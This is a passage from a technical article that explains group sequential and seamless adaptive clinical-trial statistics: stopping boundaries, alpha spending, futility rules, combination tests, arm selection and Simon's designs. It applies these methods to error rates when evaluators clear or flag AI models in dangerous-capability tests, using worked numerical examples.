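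With two equal halves, the final z-score is therefore (*Z*₁ + *Z*\*)/√2, where *Z*₁ comes from the first half and *Z*\* from the second. If *Z*₁ is 1.5, the trial continues, and *Z*\* must be at least 1.96 × √2 − 1.5, or 1.27, for the final score to reach 1.96. With a useless drug, this happens about 10% of the time. Averaged over every first-half result that lets the trial continue, and counting false positives in both directions, the second look adds 3.3 percentage points to the 5% error rate at the first, for a total of 8.3%. Stallard's *Decision making in phase II/III trials using early endpoint data* derives boundaries for a one-sided test in the same way, by finding critical values that bring the total error rate to the permitted alpha.

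### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

The two best-known solutions date from the 1970s. Pocock used the same critical value at every look. O'Brien and Fleming made the early boundary much higher so the final one could stay close to 1.96. With two looks, their boundary is constant for *B*(*t*), since 2.796 × √½ is 1.977.

| Boundary | Critical value halfway | Critical value at the end | Two-sided error rate |
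|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.960 | 1.960 | 8.3% |
| Pocock | 2.178 | 2.178 | 5% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 2.796 | 1.977 | 5% |

A trial with Pocock's boundary is more likely to stop early than one with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, but it needs more patients if it runs to the end. In an example from the University of Washington slides, a trial with a single analysis needs 165 patients per arm for 90% power. With four analyses, it needs 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary and 195 under a Pocock type. According to the slides, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

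The older Haybittle-Peto rule is simpler. In its modified form, researchers stop early only if the p-value is 0.001 or less, and they subtract 0.001 from the final threshold for each interim look. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The rule avoids raising the error rate however strongly the looks are correlated, provided each p-value is valid.

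### Spending alpha

Researchers cannot always look at the data when they planned to. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol in 3,837 patients, used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for seven looks. At the sixth, the z-score of 2.82 crossed the boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. The boundaries assumed equal numbers of deaths between looks, but the monitoring board had scheduled its meetings around its members' calendars. DeMets and Lan (1994) explain in *Interim Analysis* how that experience led them to a more flexible method.

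Their alpha spending function, written α\*(*t*), states how much of the permitted error the researchers may have used by information fraction *t*. It starts at zero and reaches the full alpha at the end. At each look, the researchers work out the information fraction, then find the critical value that brings the total probability of a false rejection so far up to α\*(*t*). Two common choices for a one-sided test are:

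- O'Brien-Fleming type: α\*(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2
- Pocock type: α\*(*t*) = α ln[1 + (e − 1)*t*]

The University of Washington slides give the example of a trial planned to end after 200 deaths, with a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. If the first look comes after 58 deaths, *t* is 0.29, and the O'Brien-Fleming type of function allows an error of 0.003%, so stopping early requires a z-score of 4.00. A second look after 110 deaths raises the total allowed error to 0.25% and lowers the required z-score to 2.81. At the final analysis, the required z-score is 1.97.

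For an AI evaluation with independent tasks, the information fraction would be the share of planned tasks the model has attempted. Evaluators could then check the interim results whenever a batch of runs finished, even if some had crashed.

### Giving up on a trial

Researchers also stop trials that seem likely to fail, which is called stopping for futility. They often base the decision on conditional power, the probability that the trial will reject the null hypothesis at the end, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining data. Because of independent increments, the final value *B*(1) is the current value, *z*√*t*, plus a change with mean θ(1 − *t*) and variance 1 − *t*. If the final critical value is *c*, then

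conditional power = Φ[(*z*√*t* + θ(1 − *t*) − *c*)/√(1 − *t*)].

In an example from the same slides, a hepatitis B trial starts with 85% power, for which θ is about 3. At an information fraction of 0.438, the new drug is doing slightly worse than the standard one, with a z-score of −0.358. If the drug works as well as the researchers originally hoped, the formula gives (−0.237 + 1.686 − 1.96)/0.75, or −0.68, which corresponds to a conditional power of 25%. If the drug has no effect, the conditional power is 0.2%.

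Researchers commonly consider stopping a trial for futility when conditional power falls below 10% or 20%. Stopping for futility reduces power, but it cannot increase false positives, because a trial that stops this way does not reject the null hypothesis. If researchers always stop at a conditional power of 20% or less, a type II error rate of 10% can rise to at most 10%/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5%, however often they check the data.

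Decisions to stop for futility can still be badly wrong. LUME-Lung 2, a trial of a lung cancer drug, stopped for futility when its conditional power was about 10%, yet the final results showed a significant benefit in progression-free survival. The interim analysis used the investigators' judgement of whether the disease had progressed, while the final analysis used central reviewers' judgement and had more follow-up. Evaluators of AI models could have a similar problem if they stopped after automated grading and experts later graded the same outputs differently.

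Futility rules can be binding or non-binding. Under a binding rule, researchers must stop when the results cross the futility boundary. Because stopping prevents some false positives, they can make the final test slightly easier to pass. *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints* discusses such designs for single-arm trials with a yes-or-no outcome, which are similar to the 30-task test. If researchers continue despite a binding rule, the easier final test can raise the error rate above alpha.

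Under a non-binding rule, the final test makes no allowance for stopping for futility, so researchers can overrule the futility boundary without increasing type I error. *Introduction to group sequential designs*, from the manual for the statistics program Stata, notes that this requires a slightly larger sample. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, generally recommends non-binding rules because researchers may need to consider safety and other outcomes before deciding whether to stop. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting checklist, asks researchers to say whether their rules were binding or non-binding.

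### The 30 tasks in two halves

In the running example, evaluators clear a model if it succeeds at two or fewer of 30 independent tasks. They wrongly clear a model with a success rate at the 20% threshold 4.4% of the time, and they clear a plainly safe model, with a 5% success rate, 81.2% of the time. Suppose they now look at the results after 15 tasks. The table gives the probability of each result in the first 15 tasks, which is the same for the second 15.

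| Successes in 15 tasks | Model at the threshold (20%) | Clearly safe model (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.52% | 46.33% |
| 1 | 13.19% | 36.58% |
| 2 | 23.09% | 13.48% |
| 3 or more | 60.20% | 3.62% |

A model with at least three successes in the first half cannot be cleared, regardless of its results in the second. The evaluators can therefore stop and declare it dangerous, meaning only that they keep the presumption of danger. Proving danger against the opposite null would still take 11 successes. Stopping early doesn't change any decision, so both error rates stay the same. A model at the threshold needs the second half only 39.8% of the time, so it attempts an average of 15 + 15 × 0.398, or about 21, tasks. Checking after every task would reduce the average to about 15.

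They might also want to clear a model early if it fails all of the first 15 tasks. A model at the threshold could then be cleared in three ways:

- no successes in the first half: 3.52%
- one success in the first half and at most one in the second: 13.19% × (3.52% + 13.19%) = 2.21%
- two successes in the first half and none in the second: 23.09% × 3.52% = 0.81%

The false clearance rate rises by 2.1 percentage points to 6.5%, because some models that fail the first 15 tasks would have succeeded at three or more of the remaining ones.

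To bring the error rate back below 5%, the evaluators could allow only one success in total. They would then clear a model if it had no successes in the first half, or one in the first half and none in the second. The probability of clearing a model at the threshold is 3.52% + 13.19% × 3.52%, or 4.0%. The probability of clearing the safe model falls from 81% to 46.33% + 36.58% × 46.33%, or 63%, but the safe model attempts only about 20 or 21 tasks on average, compared with 29 or 30 when the evaluators stop early only for danger.

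Fifteen straight failures are weak evidence for early clearance. Pocock's boundary for two looks at a one-sided 5% level requires a p-value of 3.04% or less, and 15 straight failures give 3.52%. An O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would allow an error of only 0.6% at 15 attempts. It would first allow clearance after 20 straight failures, which happen 1.2% of the time at the threshold. A single interim look after 20 attempts would raise the false clearance rate only to 4.8%, even with two successes still allowed at the end. The Haybittle-Peto rule would never allow early clearance here, because even 30 straight failures have a probability of 0.12%.

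Conditional power also shows why stopping early for danger does little to reduce a safe model's chance of clearance. After 15 tasks, a safe model with no successes still has a 96% chance of clearance. The chance is 83% with one success, 46% with two, and zero with three. A rule to stop when the chance falls below 20% would therefore stop a model at exactly three successes, when it could no longer be cleared anyway.

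In the same example, ignoring a binding rule can raise the error rate. Suppose evaluators agree to continue only if the model fails all of the first 15 tasks, and in return allow up to three successes in total. If they follow the rule, they wrongly clear a model at the threshold 2.3% of the time, but they clear the safe model only 46% of the time. If they continue despite one, two or three early successes, they wrongly clear a model at the threshold 12.3% of the time.

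### How futility and efficacy swap roles

In a drug trial, stopping early for efficacy uses up some of the allowed false-positive rate (alpha), but stopping for futility does not. If the null hypothesis in an AI evaluation is that the model is dangerous, clearing the model corresponds to stopping for efficacy, and giving up on clearance corresponds to stopping for futility.

| Early results | Drug trial | AI evaluation that presumes danger |
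|---|---|---|
| Few successes | Stop for futility. No cost in type I error. | Clear the model. **Uses up alpha.** |
| Many successes | Stop for efficacy. **Uses up alpha.** | Declare danger. No cost in type I error. |

This is easy to overlook because in both situations few successes make further testing look like a waste of money. But a developer that skips the rest of a benchmark because the early scores are low, a practice the Frontier Model Forum describes, is clearing the model early. If the developer presumes the model is dangerous, it needs to set a boundary for that decision before it sees the scores.

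If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, low scores would lead to a futility stop, and alpha would limit the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed dangers. *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* similarly notes that in drug trials the significance level controls the risk of wrongly stopping for efficacy, while a futility stop may depend on an imprecise interim estimate.

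The asymmetry helps an evaluator who expects most models to be dangerous, because testing usually ends quickly. It is less helpful for a developer with many weak models, since safe models have to complete nearly the whole test. Early clearance can still be worthwhile if each task is very expensive, but it requires a stricter final limit, more tasks or a later first look.

### Sequential tests of AI models

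Researchers have tried group sequential methods on AI models, though for ordinary benchmarks, not dangerous capabilities. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock boundaries to existing results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The six datasets had about 14,400 examples in total. Testing started with 600 examples and added 100 at a time.

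Stopping once the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 2.5 points either side of the score used 20% of the examples. Stopping at 3 points used about 15%, and stopping at 1.5 points used about half. The method also saved at least 60% of the effort for most pairs of models whose scores differed by more than 2 points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set of examples. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that sequential methods may save little when models are close together.

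These savings would not carry over to a small test of dangerous capabilities. Even if the results are analyzed only once, measuring a success rate near 20% to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 980 independent tasks. That is a small fraction of a benchmark with 14,400 examples, but far more than a set of 30 difficult hacking tasks can provide.

Arviv and colleagues offer six rules for when to stop:

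- **Efficacy:** the difference between two models is statistically significant.
- **Equivalence:** the difference lies within a margin too small to matter.
- **Precision:** the confidence interval is narrow enough.
- **Threshold crossing:** the score is confidently above or below a set level.
- **Futility:** a meaningful difference is unlikely to appear.
- **Diminishing returns:** more examples would barely improve the estimate.

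The fourth rule is the right one for a capability threshold, because the precision and diminishing-returns rules can both end a test while the interval still includes the threshold. In one experiment, Arviv and colleagues discarded models that scored below 60 points and measured the others to within 2 points, using 30% of the full sample budget. In a safety evaluation, discarding a low-scoring model would mean releasing it, so a mistake would do much more harm than it does when a developer is choosing among its own candidates.

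The method assumes that observations are independent, that the test statistic is roughly normal and that evaluators fix the number of looks in advance. Independence is doubtful in at least one of the datasets, HallusionBench, which has 1,129 questions on only 346 images, so a model that misreads one image may get several questions wrong. Normality is a reasonable approximation with thousands of examples and a middling score, but not with 15 tasks and a success rate of 5%, so exact binomial probabilities are better for the 30-task test. For simplicity, the experiments that ranked several models did not correct for multiple comparisons.

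In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute presents optstop, software that keeps sampling until a Bayesian estimate of performance is precise enough or has stopped improving. In nine test settings with about 200 items and ten attempts at each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts with little change in the scores.

Pilditch notes that early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, because a long run of failures can make an estimate look precise before the first success appears. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, his software therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this safeguard, so he tested it separately. The software controls the width of the interval but does not limit false clearance. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value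 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The software is therefore better suited to measuring a model's performance than to certifying that it is below a threshold.

### Stopping for any reason

Arviv and colleagues write that users may in principle end a test for any reason without losing the statistical guarantees. This is true if the user stops at one of the planned looks and concludes only what the boundary supports. The boundaries limit the probability of ever crossing one by mistake, and stopping sooner leaves fewer chances to cross.

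Suppose evaluators run out of money after 15 tasks, when the model has succeeded once, a rate of 7%. They may stop, but this result is not enough to clear the model, because a model at the 20% threshold would succeed at most once in 15 tasks 16.7% of the time. DeMets and Lan likewise say that researchers who end a trial early because of outside information cannot claim significance if the results have not crossed a boundary. The researchers can still report a repeated confidence interval, which replaces the usual 1.96 with the critical value for that look. These intervals allow for all the planned looks, so they remain valid even if the researchers stop at one of them for an unrelated reason.

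Stopping early can raise the error rate if evaluators use the results to choose when to analyze them. Suppose they check after every task and clear the model as soon as an ordinary one-sided p-value is 5% or less. They would stop after 14 tasks with no successes, 22 with one or 30 with two. Each rule alone would wrongly clear a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time, but together they do so 8.6% of the time.

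Spending functions allow unplanned interim analyses, but they still assume that the timing does not depend on the data. DeMets and Lan report that someone trying hard to abuse a spending function can double the error rate, although with the common functions even calculated attempts raise it only slightly. E-processes avoid this restriction because they measure evidence in a way that stays valid no matter when one stops.

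Early stopping also biases the score. The FDA warns that researchers who stop a trial when a drug looks especially good will, on average, overestimate its effect. Likewise, evaluators who stop when a model looks especially weak will underestimate its ability. A developer that clears a model after 15 straight failures should therefore not report a success rate of zero without an interval that accounts for the early stop.

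## Selecting arms midway and combining both stages

Picking the arm that looks best at an interim analysis makes its effect look larger than it is. Stopping a trial when its results happen to look good causes a similar bias. A seamless trial selects an arm this way by design, then includes that arm's early results in the final test. Statisticians can correct for the resulting bias, but in an AI evaluation their corrections guard only against false alarms, not false clearances.

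### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose evaluators try three elicitation methods on 15 tasks each, and the model's true success rate is 20% with all of them. Each method averages three successes, but the best of the three averages 4.3, or 29%, because the evaluators keep whichever method was luckiest. On 15 new tasks, the selected method averages only three. Pooling its results from both stages gives an average estimate of 24%, so the new data halve the bias.

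The second-stage results alone would give an unbiased but less precise estimate. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, reviewed many ways to correct the pooled estimate and found that unbiased estimates there also tend to be less precise, so their typical error can be larger than that of the uncorrected estimate.

The winner's luck also raises the type I error rate. If researchers compare three arms that have no real effect with a known baseline, in two equally large stages, the pooled z-score of an arm chosen in advance averages zero. But if they keep the arm with the best first-stage result, its first-stage z-score averages 0.85 and its pooled z-score averages 0.85/√2, or 0.60, so the pooled score crosses the usual threshold of 1.96 too often.

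| Arms in the first stage | Average first-stage z-score of the best arm | Average pooled z-score | Chance of a pooled z-score above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 9.1% |

### Combining p-values from two stages

A combination test keeps the two stages' data apart until the end. Researchers calculate one p-value from the first stage and another from the new patients in the second, then merge them with a formula they fixed before the trial. The most common is the inverse normal formula:

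*Z* = *w*₁Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*₁) + *w*₂Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*₂), where *w*₁² + *w*₂² = 1.

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*) is the z-score for a one-sided p-value of *p*. If the null hypothesis is true, the two z-scores are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Their weighted sum has variance *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 1, so it follows the same curve. Researchers can therefore compare it with 1.96 as usual. Equal weights of √½ suit stages of equal size.

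The researchers have to set the weights in advance. Someone who chose them after seeing both p-values could give more weight to the stage with the smaller one, which would raise the type I error rate from 2.5% to as much as 6.2%.

The second p-value must also meet a condition that Friede, Stallard and Parsons (2020), in *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection*, call "p-clud". If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the second p-value is at or below any number *u* must be no more than *u*, whatever happened in the first stage. For example, it can be at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. P-values from new, independent patients meet this condition. Exact binomial p-values from small samples also meet it, but they tend to be too large, which reduces power somewhat.

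Trials that measure survival can easily break the condition, because first-stage patients are still alive and being followed during the second stage. *Designing an adaptive trial with treatment selection and a survival endpoint* (Jennison, Jenkins and Stone, 2019) gives the example of researchers who see that patients on one treatment have a better outlook, so they follow those patients for longer and recruit fewer new ones. This can bias the second-stage result in the treatment's favour. The paper's solution is to assign each patient's whole history to the stage in which the patient joined, and to fix the length of follow-up at the outset. An AI evaluator would break the condition by reusing tasks that the chosen method had already solved, and even new tasks may be too similar to the old ones to count as independent.

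### A closed test of three elicitation methods

The combination test allows the researchers to change the trial between stages, but it doesn't correct for having chosen the best of several arms, so they also need closed testing. They test each arm's null hypothesis and every combination of those hypotheses, such as "neither A nor B works". They conclude that A works only if they reject A's own hypothesis and every combination that includes it.

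Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model gives attackers dangerous uplift, and try elicitation methods A, B and C. The null hypothesis for each method is that it elicits no dangerous uplift from the model, so a type I error is a false alarm. The first-stage p-values are 0.03 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.40 for C. The evaluators keep A and test it on new tasks in the second stage, where its p-value is 0.02. They weight the two stages equally and use a one-sided alpha of 2.5%.

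For a combination of hypotheses, they apply the Bonferroni correction to the first stage, multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of methods in the combination. The second stage needs no correction because only A is left.

| Null hypothesis | First-stage p-value | Second-stage p-value | Combined p-value | Below 0.025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift with A | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0027 | Yes |
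| No uplift with A or B | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0054 | Yes |
| No uplift with A or C | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0054 | Yes |
| No uplift with A, B or C | 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0082 | Yes |

In the first row, the p-values correspond to z-scores of 1.881 and 2.054, which combine to (1.881 + 2.054)/√2, or 2.78. In the last row, the first-stage z-score falls to 1.341 and the combined z-score to 2.40. The evaluators can reject all four hypotheses, so they conclude that the model gives dangerous uplift with method A. The p-value to report is the largest of the four, 0.0082.

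To see why this limits false alarms, suppose the model gives uplift with C but not with A or B. Evaluators can wrongly conclude that there is uplift with A or B only if they reject the hypothesis "no uplift with A or B". That hypothesis is true, and they test it at 2.5%, so they make this mistake at most 2.5% of the time. The same argument works for any other set of true hypotheses.

In this example, the second stage would have been enough by itself, since 0.02 is below 0.025. If A's second-stage p-value had been 0.04, a test of the new data alone would have failed, but combining it with the first stage would have given a largest combined p-value of 0.014. With this first stage, A would succeed with any second-stage p-value up to 0.076.

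Evaluators could also keep more than one method. Friede and colleagues describe a rule that keeps every arm within ε of the best, though they cite earlier work finding that keeping only the best is often close to optimal. If A and B had both continued, the combinations that include both would need a correction in the second stage as well as the first. Once evaluators drop a method, they can no longer reject its null hypothesis.

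Using this test on elicitation methods is an extrapolation, but researchers have used it in drug trials. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* describes a trial of crofelemer that compared three doses with a placebo and continued with the best dose. The trial combined its stages with the inverse normal formula and a closed test, at a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. Related methods also work when each outcome is a success or a failure, as in most AI tasks. In simulations in *Seamless Clinical Trials with Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs* (Zhu, Yu and Lai, 2023), a closed combination test had type I error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, against a target of 2.5%. But the simulated trials had 800 patients and success rates of at least 50%, which is far from the conditions of the 30-task test.

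### Pooling the data and raising the bar

In 2003, Stallard and Todd proposed an alternative that extends group sequential boundaries to the choice of an arm. They pool all the data on the selected arm and make the final test harder to pass. Stallard explains that they first work out how large the best first-stage result would tend to be if no treatment had any effect. They then add the independent contribution of the second stage and raise the critical value until the chance of a false positive falls to alpha. In his example, with three doses and a fifth of the final data available at the interim analysis, the critical value is 2.19 instead of 1.96.

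Under this design, researchers can continue with another dose if the best-looking one causes side effects. The other dose's first-stage result can only be lower, so the error rate stays under control. But they must continue with only one dose or, in a later version, with a number fixed in advance. With a combination test, they can keep any number of arms for any reason and can change the size of the second stage.

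Friede and colleagues warn that combination tests may be less powerful in some settings. Hampson and Jennison (2014) found in *Optimizing the data combination rule for seamless phase II/III clinical trials* that the size of the loss depends on the details. They simulated a migraine trial with five doses and compared six ways to reach the final decision. When only one dose worked, the most powerful was an older rule that, like Stallard and Todd's, pools the selected dose's data from both stages and raises the critical value, in this case to 2.245. The inverse normal formula came a close second when paired with Dunnett's test, which corrects for several comparisons with the same control group and is less strict than Bonferroni. The other three combination tests had less power than a test that ignored the first stage.

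Across all the patterns of effects tested, the pooled rule and the inverse normal formula with Dunnett's test were at least 97% as efficient as the best possible rule, so they needed at most about 3% more patients. The inverse normal formula's efficiency fell as low as 91% with Simes's test, which is never less powerful than Bonferroni. The test that ignored the first stage was 82% to 97% as efficient as the best possible rule. Evaluators can therefore use a flexible combination test and lose almost no power, but they should replace the Bonferroni correction, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow, with a more powerful one.

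Whether selecting an arm midway is worthwhile depends on how much the arms differ. Jennison and colleagues compared a trial that drops one of two treatments midway with one that keeps both, using the same number of patients. When only one treatment worked, dropping the other raised power from 78% to 86%. When the second treatment was two-thirds as effective as the first, both designs had about the same chance of choosing the better one and proving its effect (69% and 70%).

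### When a useless arm wins

All these methods limit the error rate across all possible trials, including those that would have selected a different arm. Gao, Ye and Zhao (2026), in *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials*, consider a narrower measure, which they call the selection-conditional error rate. Among the trials in which a particular ineffective treatment is selected, it is the proportion in which that treatment is wrongly declared effective.

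In the main example, one of five treatments works, three do nothing and one is slightly harmful. Each group has 100 patients per stage, and the researchers continue with the treatment that looks best after the first stage. About 89% of trials select the treatment that works. In the 9% that select one with no effect, the closed combination test, run at a one-sided alpha of 5%, wrongly declares it effective 9.4% of the time, nearly twice the nominal 5%. Over all trials the error rate is about 1%, because trials seldom select a treatment with no effect.

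A useless treatment can be selected over an effective one only if its first-stage results are very lucky, and the combination test counts that luck as evidence. Gao and colleagues' selective Gaussian test instead compares the pooled z-score only with results that would have led to the same selection. If the treatment needed a pooled z-score of at least *L* to be selected, and its score was *W*, its p-value is [1 − Φ(*W*)]/[1 − Φ(*L*)]. A score of 2.2 would ordinarily have a p-value of 0.014, but if the treatment needed at least 1.0 to be selected, the p-value rises to 0.088.

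| Test | Error rate over all trials | Error rate when a zero-effect treatment wins | Power when the effective treatment wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed combination test | 1.0% | 9.4% | 68% |
| Selective Gaussian test | 0.5% | 4.9% | 71% |
| Second stage only | 0.5% | 4.9% | 55% |

The selective test does better on every measure here, but it works only if the researchers specify their selection rule exactly and follow it. Evaluators who choose an elicitation method partly by judgement cannot use it.

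Gao and colleagues argue that the selection-conditional error rate is often more relevant because a regulator decides about the treatment that was selected. This is their own view, and they note that American and draft international guidelines refer only to error over the whole trial.

An earlier paper, *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2022), makes the opposing case. It treats selection and testing as one procedure, judged by its final rejections. A method that limits errors within every possible selection also limits them on average, so it is already a valid familywise method. For any selection-conditional method, there is therefore a familywise one at least as powerful, and dropping the stricter requirement may allow it to reject more false hypotheses. Gao and colleagues accept this result but reply that it applies only if the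 familywise rate is the right target. Their example doesn't contradict the result, because the closed combination test is not the most powerful familywise method possible.

For an overall verdict on an AI model, the familywise rate seems the better one to control. The 9.4% arises when a useless arm beats one that works. If evaluators select a useless elicitation method while another brings out a real danger, and then declare the model dangerous, their verdict is correct even though they have blamed the wrong method. A false alarm about the model is possible only if no method gives dangerous uplift. If all the methods are equally useless, each has the same error rate when selected, so the selection-conditional rate equals the overall one. The selection-conditional rate matters more if the developer will act on the selected method, for example by blocking the tools it uses.

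### Dropping a method before clearing a model

Dropping an arm in a drug trial, like stopping for futility, can reduce power but can't create false positives. A faulty choice of dose can still cause a whole research programme to fail and deprive medicine of a useful treatment, as Spivack, Cheng and Levin point out in *Adding dose modifications into Phase II and Phase II/III seamless trials*. Similarly, in an evaluation that tries to prove danger, dropping the wrong method may hide the danger, but it won't cause a false alarm.

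When evaluators want to clear a model, the null hypothesis is instead that the model is at or above the threshold. Attackers can use whichever method works best, so evaluators have to rule out a dangerous success rate with every method. As with several domains, each test can use the full alpha, but the model has to pass them all. If evaluators drop a method after a poor first stage, they haven't rejected its null hypothesis, and they could falsely clear the model based only on the method they kept.

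The running example shows how often this might happen. Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of tasks with method B, which makes it dangerous, but at only 5% with A or C. Evaluators try each method on 15 tasks, keep the one with the most successes (breaking ties at random), and try it on 15 more. They clear the model if the kept method has two or fewer successes in its 30 tasks. If all results are independent, they drop B about 16% of the time and clear the model in 48% of those cases. Including the cases in which they keep B but it has two or fewer successes, they clear this dangerous model 9.6% of the time. If they had tried all three methods on 30 tasks each and cleared the model only if every method had two or fewer successes, the rate would have been 2.9%.

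This happens because nobody tests B again after dropping it. A thousand more tasks with method A would measure A's success rate precisely but leave B's as uncertain as before. Selection bias isn't the cause, because choosing the highest score makes a model look more dangerous, which protects against false clearance. If the model had a 20% success rate with all three methods, the same procedure would clear it only 0.3% of the time.

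The danger is even greater if a method improves with effort. Fine-tuning may fail at first and succeed after weeks of work, and an agent may solve nothing until it gets a larger budget. B's early results then come from an unfinished method, and even a large first stage could not show what a patient attacker would achieve with it.

Before dropping a method from a clearance test, evaluators should therefore be able to show one of two things:

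- **The method's own results rule out a dangerous success rate.** Dropping it is then an early clearance of that method, which requires a boundary set in advance. A low ranking is not enough. A method with one success in 15 tasks could still have a true success rate of 28%, at 95% confidence.
- **The kept method brings out at least as much capability.** This is plausible if it includes all the dropped method's tools and prompts. Evaluators can check by running both on the same tasks, with a margin fixed beforehand as in a non-inferiority trial.

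In both cases, evaluators must have tested the dropped method with the time, budget and skill that a realistic attacker could bring to it. If neither condition holds, they may still drop the method to save money, but they can conclude only that the model is below the threshold with the methods they kept. They should still presume that the model is dangerous.

Meeting the first condition reduces power. Suppose evaluators test each method with the running example's two-look rule that allows only one success. If they require all three methods to pass, they clear a dangerous model at most 4.0% of the time, whichever method brings out the danger. Testing a safe model with a 5% success rate under every method takes about 61 attempts on average, nearly the same as the 60 used when they keep only the winner. But they clear this model only 25% of the time, compared with 64% when they keep only the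 winner.

Adding a method midway is safer than dropping one. In a clearance test, the model has to pass the new method as well as the others, so the addition cannot increase false clearances. In a test meant to prove danger, a new method adds another chance of a false alarm, which evaluators have to allow for. *An Adaptive Phase II Trial Design for Dose Selection and Addition* (2026) extends a closed test of three doses to cover a dose that researchers add for the second stage. Spivack and colleagues give an invented example based on a real trial of coenzyme Q10 for the nerve disease ALS, with a one-sided alpha of 10%. After middling first-stage results, the researchers continue with the better dose, 2,700 mg a day, and add one of 3,000 mg. They test the new dose only if the original one succeeds, at a stricter 3.7% level and using only second-stage patients. An evaluator who thought of a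 better version of method A after the first stage could do the same.

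## Dividing samples between stages, arms and tests

Researchers running a seamless trial must divide a limited number of patients between its two stages. They will often keep the wrong dose if the first stage is too small. Making it too large usually lets them keep the right dose but may leave them too few patients to prove that it works.

Suppose researchers have 240 patients and three doses. One dose improves the outcome by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the other two have no effect. The researchers already know how untreated patients fare, so they need no control arm. They keep the dose with the best average outcome in the first stage and test it using only second-stage data, at a one-sided alpha of 2.5%.

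| First-stage patients per dose | Second-stage patients | Chance of keeping the right dose | Chance of proving it works, if kept | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 216 | 55% | 96% | 52% |
| 20 | 180 | 67% | 92% | 61% |
| 30 | 150 | 73% | 86% | 63% |
| 40 | 120 | 78% | 78% | 61% |
| 60 | 60 | 86% | 49% | 42% |

The best of these splits puts 90 patients, or 38%, in the first stage, but any share between a quarter and a half does almost as well. If the final test also counted the first-stage patients who took the chosen dose, a large first stage would take fewer patients away from that test, so the best share would probably be somewhat higher.

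The amount of evidence needed from the first stage also depends on what comes next. Pan (2026), in *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)*, simulated early trials of a treatment for a rare childhood cancer. In one scenario, about 35% of the trials that got as far as choosing a next study had enough evidence for either a larger single-arm study or a randomised trial in similar patients, but not for giving the treatment earlier in the disease. Similarly, a screening score might justify running more agent tasks but not a trial with human participants.

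### Simon's two-stage designs

In a trial with one arm, the split of patients between stages determines how soon researchers can abandon a useless drug. The statistician Richard Simon published the standard two-stage designs in 1989 for cancer trials that count how many patients respond to treatment. Researchers stop after the first stage if too few patients respond. Otherwise they treat more patients and call the drug promising if the total number of responses is high enough.

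Many designs meet the same error limits, and Simon identified two of them. His optimal design has the lowest expected number of patients if the drug is useless, while his minimax design has the lowest maximum number. Suppose a useless drug has a 10% response rate and a worthwhile one has 30%, and the researchers want a type I error rate of at most 5% and at least 80% power.

| Design | First-stage patients | Continue if at least | Maximum patients | Promising if at least | Expected patients if the drug is useless |
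|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10 | 2 respond | 29 | 6 respond | 15.0 |
| Minimax | 15 | 2 respond | 25 | 6 respond | 19.5 |

With a useless drug, there is a 73.6% chance that at most one of the first 10 patients responds, in which case the optimal design stops the trial. It needs the other 19 patients only 26.4% of the time, so it uses an average of 10 + 19 × 0.264 = 15.0 patients. The optimal design suits researchers who expect most drugs to fail, while the minimax design is better when patients are hard to find.

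The 30-task test is similar when evaluators look once and stop if the model already has three successes. For a model at the 20% threshold, looking halfway through means running an average of 21.0 tasks. The best time to look is after 16 tasks, but that lowers the average only to 20.9. Looking after 10 tasks would raise it to 23.6, because such a model often wouldn't have three successes by then.

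### INHANCE: a fixed first stage

INHANCE was a seamless trial of indacaterol, an inhaled drug for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In the first stage, patients received one of four doses of indacaterol, a placebo, or an existing drug (formoterol or tiotropium). *Phase II/III Adaptive Design with Treatment Selection* (Bretz, Lawrence and Thomas, 2007) presents the plan for a trial that matches INHANCE, without naming the drug.

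| Arm | Planned first-stage patients | Planned new patients in the second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two doses kept | 115 | 285 | 400 |
| Each of the two doses dropped | 115 | 0 | 115 |
| Placebo | 115 | 285 | 400 |
| Tiotropium | 115 | 285 | 400 |
| Formoterol | 115 | 0 | 115 |
| All seven arms | 805 | 1,140 | 1,945 |

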